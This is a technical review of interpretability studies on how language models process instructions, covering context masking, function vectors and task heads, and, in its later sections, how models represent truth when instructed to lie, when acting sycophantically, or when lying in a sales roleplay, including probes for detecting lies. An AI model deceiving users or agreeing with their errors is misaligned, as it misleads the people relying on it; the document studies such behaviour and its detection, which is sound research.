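The experiments so far hide the instruction from the input throughout the model. Hiding it only in the upper layers shows how far up the model still depends on it. *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (Sia, Mueller and Duh, 2024) introduced this method, called *layer-from context masking*. The main task was translation between English and French. The prompt contained an instruction, five translated examples, or both, followed by the sentence to translate.

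The researchers set the attention scores for the instruction, the examples or both to minus infinity from a chosen layer upwards, and left the layers below unchanged. They repeated this for every starting layer and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The prompts used only "Q:" and "A:" as markers to avoid revealing the task.

When the mask started in a low layer, the models hardly translated. As the starting layer moved up through the middle of the model, the score rose steeply, and this rise could account for more than 80% of the best possible score. When the mask started higher still, it made little or no difference. An earlier version of the study, also by Sia and colleagues, gives the figures for LLaMA-7B.

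| Model | Layers | Task | Layer from which hiding the context stops mattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | Translation | About 25 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | Translation | 15 to 20 |
| LLaMA-7B | 32 | English to French | About 18 |
| LLaMA-7B | 32 | French to English | About 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | English to French | About 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | French to English | About 13 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 30 | Writing code | About 19 |

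The number of examples had little effect on this layer. The results for GPT-Neo and BLOOM are mainly about examples, because these models could barely translate from an instruction alone.

There are layers in which the model no longer needs the description of the task but still needs the sentence to be translated. When Sia and colleagues hid that sentence as well, the Llama models' score recovered much later and more slowly, often reaching its plateau only a few layers from the top. In the earlier version, Sia and colleagues hid the entire input, and GPT-Neo and LLaMA-7B never got back to their normal scores.

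Different parts of a task can reach this point at different layers. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same mask to four models on 15 two-step tasks, which the models had to infer from five examples. One task was to give the opposite of a word and capitalize it, so that "fast" becomes "Slow". The models often gave the result of only one step, such as "slow" without the capital, when the mask started in the middle layers, but they gave the full answer when it started in later layers. The pattern also appeared on TRACE, a test of complex written instructions with several kinds of constraint.

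Exact-match scoring would count "slow" as a complete failure, although the model found the right word and only got the format wrong. The full cut by Waldis and colleagues hides the instruction from the output tokens altogether, so it can't show whether the model picks up the criterion and the answer format at different depths.

Sia and colleagues argue that once hiding the task no longer matters, the model has already incorporated the task into its representations of the query. If these include the vectors for the words of the sentence to be translated, those vectors would carry the task until the model uses it. That would count against the view that instructions affect only how the model produces its answer.

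However, the method can't show which tokens hold the task. A mask that starts at layer 16 leaves 15 layers in which the "A:" before the translation, and every word the model then generates, can attend directly to the instruction. These tokens can carry information about the task to later layers in their own residual streams. The score would then level off in the same way even if the source sentence held no trace of the task. This is a serious possibility, because Li and colleagues found that the colon just before the answer can often restore a task by itself, while earlier formatting tokens rarely can.

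The reverse cut described earlier could decide between the two. It would hide the task from everything after the source sentence but not from the sentence itself. If the model still translated, the sentence's tokens would have to be carrying information about the task. If it didn't, comparing its scores for French and English words would show whether it had lost the task completely or still favoured the right language.

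## Copying instruction representations between runs

Masking shows up to which layer a model still needs access to its instruction, but not which tokens contain the task information in later layers. Activation patching copies a token's activations into another run, which can test whether they contain enough information to make the model do the same task there.

The first studies of this kind used worked examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models several question-and-answer pairs and copied the vector at the last token before the answer, from one of the middle layers. When they used it to overwrite the matching vector in a run with a new question and no examples, the model performed the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from a few attention heads rather than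 from everything at one layer.

### Function vectors from examples and from instructions

Suppose the task is to name a country's capital. The method of Todd and colleagues has three steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for the task that it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token. Averaging over Japan, Chile and Egypt removes most of what is specific to one country and keeps what the prompts have in common.
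2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task. Then replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and see how much more probable the right answer becomes.
3. Pick the heads with the largest effects across many tasks, and add up their averages for the capital task.

If āₕ is the average output of head h on the task, then

effect of h = p(right answer with āₕ inserted) − p(right answer without it)

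function vector = Σ āₕ, over the chosen heads

Researchers add this vector to the residual stream of another run, about a third of the way up the model.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method to written instructions. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so for step 2 they used other uninformative prompts: strings of tokens about as probable as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. Llama-3.1-405B wrote the instructions, and the researchers kept the five that worked best on each task. They tested 50 datasets, mainly on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and built each vector from 20 heads.

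In the best models, adding the instruction vector raised accuracy on bare questions from below 20% to above 50%. The vector generally worked better in models trained to follow instructions than in base models. It worked poorly when the prompt contained examples with shuffled answers, so a vector that can replace a missing instruction may not be able to override misleading examples.

The models relied mostly on different heads for instructions and for examples. The two sets of 20 chosen heads had seven in common in the 3B models and four in the 8B models. Even four is more than chance would predict, since an 8B model has 1,024 heads and two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 on average. The heads chosen with examples had larger individual effects, which Davidson and colleagues take as a sign that models use more heads to infer a task from an instruction than from examples.

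They also built mixed vectors, choosing the heads with one kind of prompt and taking the averages from the other. Choosing heads with instructions and taking averages from examples mostly worked better than the opposite combination. So the heads that matter most for instructions are also of some use with examples, but the heads that matter most for examples are less useful with instructions.

Adding both vectors together worked better than adding either one alone in every model but the base Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models, so part of the gain comes from making a larger change in the same direction. The two vectors may also carry different information.

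Function vectors are built from attention head outputs at the last token of the prompt, so they are evidence about how the model produces its answer. They show that the task reaches this token in a compact form, by partly different routes depending on how the prompt specifies it. They don't show how the instruction affected the model's processing of the text before that token.

### The last token of the instruction

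Bigoulaeva and colleagues looked for a representation of the task earlier in the prompt, at the full stop or colon that ends the instruction. They wrote two pairs of tasks, with about 200 queries per task, and the tasks in each pair differed only in the instruction. Given an adjective, the model had to state either its comparative or its antonym. Given an animal, it had to state either its typical colour or whether it can fly. They tested OLMo-2 at 1 and 7 billion parameters, each as a base model and after two successive stages of post-training. As a check, they also used four harder tasks from BigBench, such as picking out a sarcastic statement.

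In the patching test described earlier, the researchers copied the full stop's vector onto a filler token in front of a bare query. In the 1B model after its first stage of post-training, copying layer 3 raised the right answer's average reciprocal rank by 0.14 on antonyms. The rise would be about the same if the right answer moved from far down the list to seventh place on every item, or to first place on 14% of items with the rest unchanged. The vector clearly carries some information about the task, but copying it is much less effective than giving the instruction.

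On the BigBench tasks, the best gains from copying were 0.01 or less in the post-trained 1B models. In the 7B models, they reached 0.14 on the sarcasm task but no more than 0.05 on the others. So the evidence for a compact, reusable summary of the instruction comes mostly from very simple tasks.

Telling the tasks apart at this token is much easier. The researchers had ChatGPT reword each instruction 200 times, recorded the vector at the end of each rewording, and trained a linear probe to identify the task. The probe was more than 98% accurate on vectors outside its training set, in both base and post-trained models. Shared vocabulary may have helped, since many rewordings of the antonym instruction presumably contain "antonym" or "opposite". Like the formatting tokens that Li and colleagues studied, the full stop holds far more information about the task than it can pass on by itself.

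### When two layers do more than their sum

Bigoulaeva and colleagues call these vectors *superadditive*. If f is the gain from copying a layer or a pair of layers, their claim is that

f(i and j together) ≥ f(i alone) + f(j alone)

Their results for the base 1B model support this on one task and contradict it on another.

| Task | Gain from each layer alone | Sum | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
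| Can the animal fly? | Layer 4: at most 0.05. Layer 8: at most 0.05 | At most 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Colour of the animal | Layer 6: 0.11. Layer 7: 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Because the inequality uses "≥", it also holds when the second layer has no effect and the two sides are equal, so a pair can satisfy it without any interaction between the layers. In the post-trained 1B model, copying layers 3 and 15 together gave 0.14 on antonyms, the same as copying layer 3 alone. Layer 15 is the last layer, so a copy there can't affect the reply.

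The significance test doesn't rescue the general claim. For each of 100 items, the researchers recorded a 1 if the inequality held and a 0 if it didn't, then ran a t-test. One of the values they report is −985.0. This is exactly the result of comparing a share of 0.5 with 50 instead of with 0.5, as if one number were a fraction and the other a percentage:

(0.5 − 50) / 0.05025 = −985.0

where 0.05025 is the standard error. Against a benchmark of 50, any share at all would look overwhelmingly significant. If this is what happened, we can work back from the reported values to the shares. The inequality held on 57% of items for layers 4 and 8 in the flying task, and on 44% for layers 6 and 7 in the colour task, with ties counted as successes.

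Some pairs of layers do seem to work together, which could have a fairly ordinary explanation. In the source run, the full stop keeps gathering information from the instruction's words through successive layers. The target run lacks those words, so after a copy at layer 4 the filler token can't gather the rest. A copy at layer 8 supplies it, but too late for the layers in between to use. With both copies, later tokens can read an early version of the instruction in the middle layers and a fuller one above. If the task needs both versions, either copy alone would achieve little.

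This would still be a problem for studies that test one layer at a time, but it wouldn't require the vectors themselves to combine in an unusual way.

### Does the instruction select a circuit?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues used a method other than patching to trace which later components, such as attention heads, use information from the instruction's last token. They replaced each nonlinear step in the model with a linear step that gives the same output for the input being studied. The run then becomes a sum of paths. Each path starts at one token, passes through or skips a head at every layer, and contributes to the scores of the possible next words.

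There are far too many paths to examine them all, so the researchers followed each head only to the token it attended to most, and later to the top two or three. They counted the paths that would, on their own, rank the right answer among the top hundred words. Even so, memory limits restricted the analysis to the 1B models.

The number of paths usually peaked at the last token of the instruction. If paths formed at random, it would fall steadily from the first token of the prompt to the last, because later tokens have fewer possible routes to the output. The flying task was an exception. The first sentence of its instruction gives the criterion and the second gives the answer format ("Print 'yes' or 'no'"), and the number of paths peaked at the full stop after the first. The model may therefore gather the criterion separately from the answer format, though this evidence comes from one instruction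 in one small model.

The researchers also recorded which attention heads lay on the paths from the instruction's last token. These heads were nearly the same for comparatives, antonyms and animal colours in the lowest layers, but differed in higher layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same components to build its instruction vector whatever the task, and that this vector selects the circuit that handles the query. Because base models also form separable vectors, the researchers attribute the ability to select a circuit to post-training.

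Selection could plausibly explain this pattern, but the pattern could also arise without it. The researchers kept only paths that lead to the right answer, which changes with the instruction. For the query "cold", it is "colder" in the comparative task and "hot" in the antonym task. Paths to different words probably run through different heads in the upper layers even without selection. The similarity in the lower layers is also unsurprising, because both adjective instructions open with "Given an adjective, state its". Since the method changes nothing in the run, it can show that the active heads vary with the instruction, but not that the vector at the full stop causes them to vary. Putting the antonym vector into a comparative run and checking whether the upper heads switch would test that.

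### Digested early or assembled just in time

Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe instruction processing as *eager*, meaning that the model processes the instruction before it reaches the query. In one sense the causal mask guarantees this. Their finding adds only that the vector at the full stop has some effect when copied by itself.

Li and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. The task could be read from formatting tokens throughout their prompts, but usually only copying the representation at the colon just before the answer restored the task in a new run. They call this representation *just-in-time*.

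The studies differ in ways that could account for much of this. Li and colleagues conveyed the task through examples, so their prompts had no position just after a sentence stating it. They also counted exact matches, which give no credit when a copy lifts the right answer from two-hundredth place to seventh. Reciprocal rank would count that as a success. They copied one layer at a time, which would miss any effect that requires copying two layers together. One study used Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and the other used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion.

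In another experiment, Li and colleagues copied the model's representation of the colon after "Q", which comes before the query, into a new run. Copying it into the same position restored almost nothing, but copying it onto the colon before the answer partly restored the task. Some usable task information was therefore present before the query appeared, although it had little effect in its usual position.

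Other results fit the just-in-time view better. In some prompts, the examples set a different task for each word in a list, such as giving the antonym of the first word and doing something else with the second. Copying the vector from before the answer restored only the first task. Representations of the later tasks formed at the commas before their answers, although copying only those representations didn't fully restore the ability. At least with examples, models seem to delay part of the work until they need it.

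The two accounts are compatible if the model stores a summary of the instruction at its end, then retrieves it at the last token of the prompt to answer. Neither study tests this directly. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested whether the vector at the full stop can help a run that has no instruction. In an ordinary run, later tokens can attend to every word of the instruction, so the model may rely little on that vector. To test whether the model needs it, one could keep the words of an antonym instruction but replace the vector at its full stop with the one from the comparative instruction. If the model still gave antonyms, it could do without the summary.

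### Heads that name the task

Davidson and colleagues found little overlap between the heads used for instructions and those used for examples, but Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found considerable overlap in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They used the logit lens, which translates each attention head's output into words by multiplying it by the matrix that the model uses to score its next word. For some heads, the resulting words described the task. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list that pairs England with London and Korea with its capital. The same head gave "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker.

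Yang and colleagues call these *lexical task heads*. A head counts as one for a given prompt if at least one of its top ten words is on a list of terms for the task. It counts as one for a style of prompt, such as instructions or examples, if it meets that test on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. Across 17 simple tasks, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of their lexical task heads.

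This is compatible with the four shared heads out of 20 in the other study. Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B, but they selected heads differently, so the amount of overlap can differ. Davidson and colleagues chose the heads that contributed most to the right answer, regardless of their output. Yang and colleagues chose heads by the words in their output, with a fairly low threshold. With an instruction, a head might also produce "cities" by echoing "city" from the prompt. Echoing can't explain the result for examples, which never mention the word.

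To test what the heads do, the researchers averaged each head's activations over many prompts, scaled the averages up, and patched them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". This recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Averages from differently worded instructions and from examples had similar effects, but averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. So the shared heads carry a signal that is specific to the task and largely independent of prompt style, but on some tasks that signal accounts for only a small part of what the model does.

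The main aim of the study was to explain why a model's accuracy depends so heavily on wording. On antonyms, accuracy differed by up to a factor of four between prompts for the same task. Prompts that led to right answers activated more of the shared heads, and more strongly. As the researchers added examples, the number of active heads or the strength of their output rose with accuracy in 14 of the 17 tasks.

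These are correlations, so Yang and colleagues also intervened on prompts that had failed. They replaced the lexical task heads' outputs with averages from successful prompts and amplified them, which corrected some of the answers. The intervention also affected a second group, the *retrieval heads*, whose outputs translate into possible answers such as "Tokyo". With a stronger task signal, more retrieval heads produced the right answer, and each gave it a higher score. In this account, a badly worded instruction often fails because it produces too weak a task signal, and the model falls back on loose association. For example, when asked who made the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes gave the name of the film instead of the maker, Dodge.

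A prompt can also activate the wrong task. One set of examples paired Siri with Apple and the Hwasong-6 missile with North Korea. The second pair is ambiguous because North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country of origin. Given the Bluesmobile, the model answered "America", naming a country instead of a maker. Ambiguous examples tended to weaken the heads for naming the maker and strengthen those for naming the country, compared with clear examples. Yang and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It comes from examples rather than instructions, though an ambiguous instruction might have the same effect.

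Researchers also use such vectors to steer models without changing the prompt. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) took the difference between activations with and without an instruction and added it during generation. Davidson and colleagues found that instruction vectors from post-trained models could raise the accuracy of several base models nearly as much as that of the post-trained models, though not for the Llama-3.2 base models. The effect depends on the strength of the steering. When Yang and colleagues activated heads for "Python" in a prompt with JavaScript code, weak activation changed nothing, moderate activation produced matching Python code 90% of the time, and excessive activation made the model repeat "Python Python". Steering shows that a vector can set a task, but the model might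 set it another way in an ordinary run.

### Processing, production or neither

Function vectors and the just-in-time representation are at the last token of the prompt, so they belong to production. The vector at the end of the instruction is at an instruction token, so by position it belongs to neither stage. If the instruction does select a later circuit, it would change processing if the circuit's heads work at the query tokens, and production if they work at the last token. Bigoulaeva and colleagues sorted their paths by the token where each one starts, so their counts don't separate these two cases.

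The account of retrieval heads fits more naturally with the view that instructions change only what the model answers. Earlier work that Yang and colleagues build on suggests that a model's representation of "Japan" makes many attributes available, including "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos", and that retrieval heads extract them. The task signal then narrows down which attribute the model produces. If the vector at "Japan" is much the same whatever the task, this matches the pattern that Waldis and colleagues propose, in which the information at the sample is stable and selection happens at the reply. But none of these studies compared the vectors at "Japan" under different tasks, so they support selection at the reply without testing whether the information at the sample is stable.

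On balance, the evidence favours production, because the most successful copies go into the last token or come from it. The tasks also make this result more likely, because a query of one familiar word leaves little to read, and a model can look up the opposite of "cold" without representing "cold" any differently. A sentence like the one about Ali and Wei would leave more room for the instruction to affect reading. Researchers could copy the instruction's vector in front of such a sentence and then block the sentence's tokens, but not the last token, from attending to it. If the copy helped just as much with the block in place, the selected circuit would belong to production, but if it no longer helped, the model would have been using the instruction while it read the sentence.

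## Instructions to give a false answer

An instruction to lie reverses the model's answer without changing the statement or the facts. For example, when a user asks whether the statement "Tokyo is in Japan" is true, the model should answer "True" if the system prompt (text placed before the user's message to set the model's behaviour) contains an instruction to be honest, and "False" if it contains an instruction to lie. Because the statement is the same in both cases, any change in how the model separates true statements from false ones must come from the instruction. Researchers call such false replies lies, and here the word means only a false answer that the model gives on request.

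This test also gives good evidence that the model has made the judgement. A model that guesses gets about half the answers right, so one that gets only 3% right when told to lie must have worked out nearly all the correct answers.

The test has a weakness that affects most of the results below. Under either instruction, the truth of the statement completely determines what the model should write. A probe that seems to detect truth may therefore be detecting the word the model is about to write. If so, the representation of truth will appear to reverse when the instruction reverses that word.

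### Patching honest activations into a lying run

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) tested Llama-2-70b-chat, an 80-layer model, on simple statements about cities, companies, animals and similar topics. It kept only statements that a smaller Llama model had classified correctly and with confidence, so that wrong answers were unlikely to come from gaps in the larger model's knowledge.

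The model was biased towards answering "False", because it tended to write a few filler words before "True". Campbell and colleagues therefore wrote the start of its reply, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". With openings like this, the model answered correctly more than 95% of the time under the best prompts to be honest, and often less than 5% of the time under the best prompts to lie.

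They then trained probes for truth on the output of each attention head at the last token before the answer. In the early and middle layers, many probes trained under the honest prompt also worked under the lying prompt, with up to 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, many transferred probes scored far below chance, some as low as 10%, and the weights of probes trained under the two prompts pointed in nearly opposite directions.

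To test whether attention outputs play a causal role in lying, Campbell and colleagues copied them from honest runs into lying runs. Copying layers 19 to 23 at the last 25 token positions raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Only 46 heads in those layers, 0.9% of all the heads in the model, made any difference, and copying just those raised accuracy to 83%. The researchers chose the heads using 50 scientific statements and one pair of prompts, but the same heads often worked with other statements and prompts. Copying them raised accuracy on statements about companies from 0.8% to 98.4% with another lying prompt, but on statements about inventions only from 19.7% to 40.2% with the original prompt.

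The effect depended heavily on how many positions the patch covered.

| Final positions patched | Correct, scientific facts | Correct, companies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Last 1 | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| Last 5 | 35.2% | 24.8% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% | 24.8% |
| Last 15 | 70.4% | 43.4% |
| Last 20 | 81.1% | 71.3% |
| Last 25 | 83.0% | 72.1% |

Patching the last token alone had almost no effect. The ready-made opening takes up about a dozen tokens, and the formatting that ends the user's turn adds a few more, so the last 15 positions probably all come after the statement. These positions, which belong to production, account for most of the recovery on scientific facts. On companies, much of the recovery came from the five positions before them, which may include the end of the statement. The lying prompt could therefore have had some effect while the model was still reading, although the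 formatting tokens might also explain this.

The layers involved come well before the ones that produce the answer. Attention in the first 40 layers contributed little directly to the choice between "True" and "False", and most of the direct contribution came from layers 45 to 75. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the estimate around layers 19 to 23. They acknowledge that the reversed signal might represent the truth, the intention to lie, or just the answer word.

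### From parallel to nearly opposite

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang and colleagues tracked the reversal layer by layer, comparing one honest prompt with 156 prompts that told the model to lie. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B, and their main results come from Llama. For each prompt and layer, they computed a factuality direction, which points from the average representation of the false statements to that of the true ones.

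In Llama, the honest and lying directions were roughly parallel until about layer 9. They then moved apart, reached a right angle in the middle layers and ended up nearly opposite. Classifiers trained separately under each prompt stayed accurate. Olmo followed the lying instructions less reliably, and its results were noisier.

Yang and colleagues measured the rotation as the largest fall in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half:

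rotation = max (cᵢ − cⱼ), with i in the first half and j in the second

where cᵢ is the cosine between the two directions at layer i. The measure is 0 if the directions never move apart and 2 if they go from parallel to exactly opposite. It averaged 1.45 across the lying prompts. As a cosine can't exceed 1, the late directions must have had an average cosine of −0.45 or lower.

Patching a few attention heads changed both the answer and the rotation, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other. The most influential heads were in layers 13 to 15. The directions begin to diverge around layer 9, so these heads can strengthen the divergence but can't start it.

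### How a fixed fact can seem to rotate

The measurements described as "rotation" could also occur if the model's representation of the fact stayed fixed, although the word suggests that the model rotates it.

Suppose the representation of a statement contains two signals. One is the fact, which adds the vector u if the statement is true and subtracts it if it is false. The other is the planned answer, which adds the vector w if the model is going to write "True" and subtracts it if it is going to write "False". When the model is honest, the two signals agree, and the factuality direction is 2(u + w). When it lies, they disagree, and the direction is 2(u − w). If u and w are at right angles and have lengths U and W, the cosine between the two directions is

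(U² − W²) / (U² + W²)

| Strength of the planned answer relative to the fact (W/U) | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.8 |

As the planned answer grows from layer to layer, the directions go from parallel to perpendicular to nearly opposite, even though u and w stay fixed. An answer signal about 1.6 times as strong as the fact signal would produce the cosine of −0.45. Probes trained separately under each prompt would stay accurate throughout, but a probe trained on the honest runs would fall below chance on the false-answer runs once the answer signal was stronger than the fact signal. This matches what both groups found.

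Training a single probe on honest and lying runs together would help decide between the two accounts. The probe would fail if the model had swapped the positions of true and false statements, as in the earlier example, but it could succeed using u alone if the fact remained in place.

### Sycophancy, another viewpoint and ordinary mistakes

Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement on three other tasks to see how general the rotation is. In the sycophancy task, the system prompt told the model to agree with the user, who then stated a wrong opinion. In the spatial task, Alice and Bob sat facing each other with an object on one side of Alice, and the model had to say where it was from Alice's point of view or from Bob's. In the last task, the researchers compared questions the model got right in at least 8 of 10 attempts with questions it got wrong at least that often, which they call hallucination.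 This task included no instruction to change the answer.

They also ran a permutation test, in which they shuffled the labels of the statements 10,000 times and measured the rotation again each time.

| Task | Average rotation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial viewpoint | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 1.16 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

Yang and colleagues report that lying, sycophancy and the spatial task show the same pattern and that hallucination doesn't. The plots of individual prompts support this, with a fairly regular change from parallel to opposite in the first three tasks and no consistent change in hallucination. But the shuffle test doesn't support the claim about sycophancy, since about 63% of the shuffles gave a rotation at least as large as the real one.

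Sycophancy is also a less clean comparison than lying because the text changes along with the instruction. The user's opinion is always wrong, so every true statement comes with a claim that it is false, and vice versa. A classifier could therefore use the user's word to separate the two groups, whether or not the model had retrieved the fact. The inserted word by itself might even help reverse the direction.

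The spatial task doesn't require a false answer, but the right answer from Bob's side is the opposite of the one the text gives for Alice. Rotation therefore isn't specific to lying, and may appear whenever the reply has to be the opposite of something the model has already represented.

The hallucination set is an awkward control for the account based on the planned answer. The selected replies are mostly wrong, so in this set too the model tends to write "True" about false statements. If the late direction reflected only the upcoming word, it should reverse here. The rotation of 0.88 and its low p-value partly fit this prediction, but the lack of a regular progression doesn't. True and false statements were also harder to separate in this set, so the direction is poorly defined, as Yang and colleagues point out.

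In the six cases where the model mostly told the truth despite being instructed to give a false answer, the rotation averaged 1.03. If the direction followed only the reply, it would hardly have rotated. But the sycophancy test shows that shuffled labels can often produce values above 1, so an average from so few cases may not reflect a real rotation.

### Following single runs through the layers

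A factuality direction is an average over many statements, so it can't show how the model handles any one of them. Yang and colleagues therefore also traced individual runs. At every layer, they measured how far the representation lay along three directions: from false to true statements, from honest to lying runs, and from successful to failed lies. These measurements gave each run a path through a three-dimensional space.

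The paths started close together and separated at about layer 9, where the average directions also began to diverge. When the model failed to lie, its path followed those of the successful lies along the honest–lying direction, but followed those of the honest runs along the success–failure direction. A representation can thus clearly reflect the instruction even if the model doesn't carry it out, which agrees with the earlier finding that task information can be present without having any effect.

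A simple classifier distinguished honest runs, successful lies and failed lies by their paths with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 77% on lying prompts that weren't in its training data. The classifier had therefore learned more than the wording of particular prompts, but some of its accuracy depended on the prompts it was trained on.

They then tried situations in which no one told the model to lie. In one, it played a Volkswagen salesman whose customer asked about the rigged emissions tests. The three kinds of run were now lies, truthful replies despite the incentive to lie, and truthful replies under an honest prompt. A classifier trained on these runs reached 82% on them, while the one trained on instructed lies reached 68%. In the other direction, the classifier trained on unprompted lies reached 76% on the instructed ones. So the two kinds of lie leave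 partly similar traces, which matters for monitoring. But each classifier scored at least 14 points lower than one trained on the kind of lie being tested, which suggests that the traces also differ.

### Where the lie comes together

These results don't show whether the effect occurs during reading or answering, because Yang and colleagues say only that they took activations from "a single token position". If that was the last token of the prompt, the rotation is part of producing the answer, but if it was the end of the statement, the instruction changed how the model represented the text as it read it. The layers where the rotation appears can't settle this, since the model could also begin to plan its answer at the end of the statement.

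In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) examined the formatting tokens between the user's question and the reply in Llama-3.1-8B. They used the logit lens to translate the representations at these tokens into words. When a prompt told the model to lie about the capital of Australia, words such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared at these tokens in the middle and later layers, before the model had written anything.

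Huan and colleagues then disabled parts of the computation and scored how convincing the resulting lies were, averaging over 200 examples. They found the following steps:

1. Around layer 10, the formatting tokens draw on the subject of the question, such as "Australia".
2. Around layers 11 and 12, they draw on the words that tell the model to lie.
3. Around layer 13, the last token of the prompt draws on the formatting tokens, and the model starts its reply from there.

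Blocking any of these steps made the model worse at lying. Disabling the part of each layer that processes tokens separately had a similar effect when this was done at the formatting tokens in roughly the first 15 layers, and the model often went back to telling the truth. The formatting tokens didn't play this role when the prompt asked for the truth.

The second step is the most informative about whether the instruction changes how the model reads the question. In the example prompt, "Tell a lie" comes before the question, so the question's tokens can draw on it. If they had passed the instruction on in a usable form, the formatting tokens could have picked it up from them, and blocking the direct route from the instruction to the formatting tokens would have done little harm. This step is close to the reverse cut that Waldis and colleagues didn't make. It is only a partial version, because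 it covered five neighbouring layers at a time, and it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from the question's tokens.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, also took their measurements at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B truthful, neutral and deceptive system prompts and trained probes to predict the answer each prompt called for. On simple statements, the probes were most accurate around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma under all three prompts.

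Long and colleagues infer from this that the factual signal survives and that the model changes its choice of word later. They say that a single boundary predicts the answer under every prompt, but they trained a separate probe for each prompt. The answer that a deceptive prompt calls for is also always the opposite of the truth, so a retrained probe would score the same whether its target was the truth or the requested answer. The results therefore can't show whether the representation holds the fact or the planned answer.

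Their second measure used sparse autoencoders to break representations down into features, then compared the average features across all statements under each prompt. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close, with a cosine above 0.95, while the deceptive average moved away sharply between layers 10 and 16 in Llama. This comparison is badly suited to detecting the flip in the paper's title. The sets contain about as many true statements as false ones, so if an instruction only swapped their positions, the overall average would stay about the same. The shift more likely reflects the deceptive instruction itself, or the state it produces.

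Not all the models in the study consistently followed the instruction to answer falsely. Mistral-7B still got 92% of the simple affirmative statements right under the deceptive prompt, and Llama-3.1-70B got 60% right. Llama-3.1-8B followed the instruction much more often on these statements, getting only 10% right, but it got 54% right on statements that joined two claims with "or".

### The same heads in lies and in sycophancy

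Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, asked whether a model that agrees with a user's mistake has failed to notice it. Pandey measured each attention head's output at the last token of the prompt and ranked the heads by how much that output changed between two conditions. For sycophancy, Pandey compared users' wrong opinions with right ones. For factual judgement, the comparison was between false and true statements, and for instructed lying, it was between prompts that asked for a falsehood and matched honest prompts.

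In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, between 40% and 87% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for telling true statements from false ones. The overlap with instructed lying was smaller in most of the seven models tested, ranging from 25% of the top heads in Phi-4 to 74% in Qwen3-8B.

Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on factual statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the model registers the error and agrees anyway. However, the experiment shows only that these heads normally help the model resist a wrong opinion. It doesn't show whether they were active in the 28% of cases in which the model gave in before they were switched off. Factual accuracy also stayed the same in Qwen3-8B, but it was already at 50%, which is chance level on true-or-false questions, so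 this is not good evidence that the Gemma result generalizes.

Pandey compared factual errors with opinions, which have no factual answer. Many of the same heads were important when models agreed or disagreed with opinions, but the direction they wrote was almost at right angles to the one for factual errors, so shared heads don't imply a shared representation. All of these measurements come from the last token of the prompt, so they describe how the model settles on a reply but don't show how it read the user's claim.

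### Facts that flip over a conversation

A model can also start to treat false answers as factual without an instruction to lie. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked yes-or-no questions at different points in a conversation and inserted each possible answer in turn, as though the model had given it. They recorded the model's representation of "Yes" or "No" and trained a classifier to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

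This avoids the problem that affects probes on a word the model has chosen itself. The researchers supplied both words for every question, and "Yes" was the factual answer to half of them, so the word alone reveals nothing about whether it is right. They summarised the results with a margin:

margin = Σ [score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer]

where the score comes from the classifier and the sum runs over the questions. A negative margin means that the non-factual answers look more factual to the classifier.

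In the simplest case, the user declared it opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The instruction alone weakened the separation between factual and non-factual answers. The separation reversed only after two more exchanges with wrong answers in the model's turns, so the examples contributed a good deal to the reversal. Gemma's accuracy on general science questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

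Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their classifier had learned which answer the model was supposed to give. They trained a new one on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, and it found a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers in both. Even this direction flipped in other conversations, but only for questions about the conversation's topic. In one conversation the model came to describe itself as conscious, and in another it described the power of chakras. Accuracy on general science facts was 95% after both conversations, but accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero.

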